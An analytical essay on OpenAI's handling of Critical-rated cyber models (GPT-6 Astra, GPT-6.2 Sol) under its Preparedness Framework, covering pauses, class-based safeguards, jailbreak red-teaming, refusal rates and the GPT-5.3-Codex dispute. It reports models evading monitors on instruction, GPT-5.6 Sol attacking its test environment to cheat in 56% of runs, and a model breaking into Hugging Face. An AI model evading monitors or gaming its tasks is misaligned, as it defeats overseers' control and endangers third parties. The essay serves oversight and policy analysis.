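Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, when a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt its development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The framework doesn't define that standard, so OpenAI had to work it out while Astra was in development.

OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said that some Astra training and tests already met the new requirements, while many others remained paused. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to secure its training systems. It held back a larger run for future versions of Astra until 28 August, four days before it designated Astra Critical.

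OpenAI can defend its partial pause on a literal reading of the framework, which requires a halt only until the company has *specified* the safeguards. By 7 August, OpenAI already had stricter requirements and was pausing work that didn't meet them. There was also no formal Critical rating until September. On this reading, the halt might end as soon as the safeguards are written down, although the framework separately requires a Critical model to have adequate safeguards during development. Someone reading the framework in 2025 would probably have expected more than a partial pause.

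The Critical standard itself is also hard to find. OpenAI described its measures in the three posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, and in Astra's system card. They include encrypted copies of the model, stricter isolation and alignment tests required before staff can use a model internally, as well as stronger refusals and more limited access to advanced hacking help for release. But a standard should also state how well the measures have to work. On one set of prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't say what percentage would have been too low. Its internal Safeguards Report contains more detail, some of which could help attackers.

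OpenAI has published reasonable evidence that the safeguards make misuse difficult. It reports that four private companies tried to break them and found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria. One part of OpenAI's own automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, excluding computation for the attacking models. That testing found new ways to get help with exploits, which OpenAI then worked to block.

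The evidence about unauthorised actions by the model itself is less convincing, because Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading them than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, and expects one part of the monitoring to be of little value soon, if it isn't already. He calls OpenAI's additional measures for GPT-6.2 Astra "not nothing" but doubts they would be enough when it mattered most.

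### GPT-6.2 Sol

OpenAI's ratings since July show both the cheaper tier catching up in cybersecurity and the flagship crossing a threshold in another area:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | High | High | Below High |
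| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | High | Critical | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | High | Critical | Below High |

In September, GPT-6 Sol was far behind Astra at exploiting recent browser flaws. Eight weeks later, OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as its most capable releases yet for cybersecurity tasks, which apparently puts the new Sol ahead of the September Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the new ratings without the scores behind them. In the system card, OpenAI lists the tests it used in the Critical decision separately from those it ran for information only.

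OpenAI would not have needed to repeat Astra's 29-hour browser attack to justify Sol's rating. If Sol performs about as well as Astra on several good proxies, treating it as equally dangerous is a cautious choice.

OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether it made GPT-6.2 Sol by training the previous Sol further, by distilling Astra, or from a new pretraining run. Footnote 6 covers only children of models below High, so the answer wouldn't change whether it applies. But OpenAI already had a Safeguards Report on Critical cyber risk for Astra, so Section 3.2, read literally, might have let it release Sol without a new assessment. OpenAI assessed Sol anyway, as the framework requires for "every frontier model".

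OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards so far to both models and strengthened its protections against distillation by outsiders. It also adjusted the models' refusals of high-risk requests because it had found that they resisted jailbreaks less well. OpenAI would have missed that drop if it had relied on Astra's September results.

Sol's price also affects the risk. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, gives the price per million output tokens as $40 for Astra and $10 for Sol. An attacker with $1,000 could buy 25 million output tokens from Astra or 100 million from Sol. Suppose both models use the same number of tokens per attempt, attempts are independent, and Astra succeeds half the time. For the price of one attempt with Astra, the attacker gets four with Sol. Sol would then need a success rate of only

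1 − 0.5^(1/4) ≈ 16%

to give the attacker the same chance of at least one success.

Sol's rise was also predictable. The first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialised programming model, in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the first general-purpose model with High safeguards, which followed in March. By July even Luna, the cheapest tier, was High. Critical ability has spread similarly, from Astra in September to GPT-6 Cyber and then Sol in November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same harness. If the pattern continues, OpenAI should plan for Luna to reach Critical within months.

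### Safeguards assigned by class

In August OpenAI also began to require some safeguards for whole classes of models. Those safeguards can cover a variant before anyone has rated it, but only if staff can tell that the variant belongs to one of the classes.

| Class | What OpenAI required | How staff can place an untested variant |
|---|---|---|
| Models "of Sol capability or higher" | Oversight of all reinforcement learning, and of tests that involve tools | By estimating its capability |
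| Astra models | Oversight whenever the model uses tools, and the strictest security | By checking which model it came from |
| Cyber models | The strictest security | By checking what its training is for |

Staff can apply the rules for Astra and cyber models on the first day of training, because they know what they are training and why. The rule for models of Sol capability is harder to apply, because staff have to estimate a model's capability before it exists, using its parent model, its planned training and the results of smaller runs. OpenAI had already underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face.

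A model can also enter the class partway through training. If it starts out less capable than Sol and overtakes it in the third week, staff need to have oversight running by then. The safest approach is to classify each run by the most capable model it could plausibly produce and keep that classification until tests justify a lower one.

This caution is affordable, even though monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computation it covers. Suppose staff see a 5% chance that a new variant belongs in the class, and the oversight would prevent any serious harm. Oversight is then worth its cost if the harm would exceed

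0.20 / 0.05 = 4

times the cost of that computation. For a run with $10 million of inference, the break-even point is $40 million. A break-in at another company could easily cause that much damage.

OpenAI had used a similar default before. In a post on cyber resilience, it wrote that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Assuming the same about Critical would now be sensible for any new model that might match Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol.

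The name "Sol" is also ambiguous. When OpenAI wrote the rule, it meant some version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it has since released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol. If the standard stays at GPT-5.6 Sol, the class will soon include almost every new model. If the standard moves to the latest Sol, which is a Critical model, a slightly weaker new variant could escape oversight. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by specifying a fixed version and a list of scores.

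Capability is also an imperfect guide to which models need oversight. OpenAI built a test in which a model faced very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while the more capable Astra never did. OpenAI's August rule would cover both models, but it could miss a less capable model with the same tendency as Sol. A good rule would therefore also depend on how related models behave.

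### Crossing before release

Developers discover a model's dangerous abilities only through testing, after training has produced them. Astra must have had most of its hacking skill for some time before 6 August, while OpenAI had not yet applied its strictest controls to it.

Research systems can also have weaker safeguards than products. After retesting, OpenAI believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The unreleased model was therefore probably more dangerous inside the company than it would have been as a product.

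OpenAI's best reply is that Astra models must now pass alignment tests before staff can use them as coding agents, and then spend an initial period in restricted use. This protects against careless internal deployment, but not during the training before the tests. OpenAI could reduce that gap by adding a warning level below Critical, like Google DeepMind's alert thresholds.

Crossing a threshold before release is especially important for AI self-improvement, because the company's own staff are the people most able to use such a model to speed up AI research. OpenAI staff used GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. OpenAI calls it the first model it is deploying *externally* that meets the High threshold in this area, which leaves open whether an internal model reached it earlier.

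### Crossing after release

Test results are only lower bounds on what a model can do. If someone finds a better prompt, harness or scoring method, a released model could turn out to be over a threshold even though its weights haven't changed.

Grading corrections have already changed measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI first scored the model's search for software flaws with a public grading program, but found that the program could not reliably trace flaws to the right source files, which limited the scores a model could achieve. It replaced the grading method for Astra's card. It also adjusted its scoring of ExploitBench, which raised scores slightly. Neither correction changed a rating, but a similar one could for a model just below a threshold.

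The choice of score can make an even larger difference. Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol ten long hacking scenarios. Its average success rate was 27%, but it solved six of the ten at least once, which matters more to an attacker who can keep trying. Similarly, if GPT-5.6 Sol attempted AISI's Zero Energy network 12 times and failed every time, its true success rate could still be as high as 22% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would be very dangerous.

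Section 3.2 doesn't clearly require OpenAI to reassess a model when a customer uses a better harness, because that isn't a new or updated deployment. The EU Code of Practice is stricter, since better test methods can be grounds for an updated report.

OpenAI often checks older models without being required to. For example, it ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the new cybersecurity tests it introduced with Astra, and the results gave no reason to raise the model's rating. OpenAI appears never to have publicly raised the rating of a model that was already on sale. Its original ratings may have been right, or it may not have looked hard enough at models it no longer considers important. It would be easier to judge which if OpenAI committed to retesting every model still on sale whenever it introduces a better test.

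### Older models with older safeguards

When a new model gets stronger safeguards, attackers can switch to an older one. If GPT-5.6 Sol remains available, Astra's much higher refusal rate may therefore protect the public less than it seems to.

A lower capability rating doesn't always mean a lower risk. Suppose Astra could complete 50% of an attacker's tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol could complete 20%. Astra refuses 91.5% of the jailbreak attempts, so about 50% × 8.5% = 4.3% of requests would succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol refuses only 59%, so 20% × 41% = 8.2% would succeed, making the older, weaker model almost twice as useful to this attacker. The completion rates are invented, and the refusal rates exclude the additional filters in OpenAI's products.

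The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every run on Zero Energy, so an attacker who gets past its refusals could rarely, if ever, use it to break into a network like that one. This is a good reason not to withdraw the model, but it applies only to attacks that require Critical ability. To guard against the many attacks that a High model can carry out, OpenAI should consider giving older models its latest filters too, although it would have to retune some of them for each model.

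### Different areas, different tiers

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are both Critical in cybersecurity, but only GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI therefore can't use it as the reference model to show that a weaker model in the same family is below High in self-improvement, as it could with GPT-6 Astra.

The difference in self-improvement is also less clear than the ratings suggest. At list prices, OpenAI could run four times as many tokens through Sol as through Astra for the same money. If research consists of many small experiments, a large team of Sol agents might speed it up as much as a smaller team of Astra agents, and ratings of single models wouldn't capture that. But many research problems depend on a few good ideas, and more copies of a weaker model may not produce them.

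In this case the consequences are limited because the Critical cyber rating already brings strict controls for both models. On the biology tests, GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than its predecessor on those for High and made a little progress on those for Critical. Mowshowitz doubts that it belongs at Critical for biology but isn't confident, and would worry more if the models weren't already Critical in cybersecurity.

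Safeguards built for one risk area only partly protect against another. Monitoring for unauthorised actions and controls that make a model's weights harder to steal help in every area. But a filter that stops people from using the model to write exploits won't stop them from using it to design a pathogen. If a future model reached Critical in biology after reaching it in cybersecurity, OpenAI would still need new safeguards against biological misuse. It is already preparing threat scenarios for that possibility.

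### When the public finds out

OpenAI disclosed Astra's possible Critical rating 27 days before release, which gave governments, customers and critics time to respond while OpenAI could still change its plans. For GPT-6.2, it apparently gave no similar warning about Sol's Critical rating or Astra's High rating in self-improvement. It published the system card on the day of release, when both models were already available to paying users.

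OpenAI could reply that the public had already heard about any cyber threshold GPT-6.2 crossed, and that advance notice of every release would be impractical. This argument is reasonable for Sol but less convincing for self-improvement, because GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model the company had released above that threshold.

OpenAI documents its later changes fairly thoroughly. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum for a 29 October update to GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest tier. Astra's card has a dated change log, which includes a correction OpenAI made to some health results after finding a mistake in the test setup. A log like this would also be a good place to record any change in a model's rating.

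Outside evidence tends to arrive after a model's release. AISI published its Zero Energy results 89 days after Astra's release and 14 days after GPT-6.2's. The tests did not include GPT-6.2 Sol, whose tier had just moved from High to Critical, so they can't confirm that change.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The release led to the clearest dispute over whether OpenAI followed its own rule. Within days, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating its Preparedness Framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

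The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about safeguards against the model acting on its own, for example by deceiving its users or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project argued that the framework required these safeguards for any model that was High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that OpenAI's experts agreed. OpenAI also said it was confident it had complied with the law.

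Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the wording ambiguous, and said OpenAI should have either admitted departing from its plan or changed the plan before the release.

OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to cause harm by itself. But OpenAI treated uncertainty inconsistently. It had no definitive proof that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, but applied the rating as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that level of capability. It also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, but used the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. The critics also made a good point that a company has a strong incentive to choose the less demanding reading of an ambiguous rule if it clarifies the rule only when a model is ready to launch.

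California does not appear to have taken any public enforcement action over the allegation. A court might find the case hard to decide, because OpenAI wrote the rule itself and could argue that it knew best what it had meant.

OpenAI avoided the same argument over Astra. It named unauthorised actions by the model as one of two routes to severe cyber harm, and required safeguards against such actions during development and after release. But version 2 still has the wording that caused the dispute for models rated only High.
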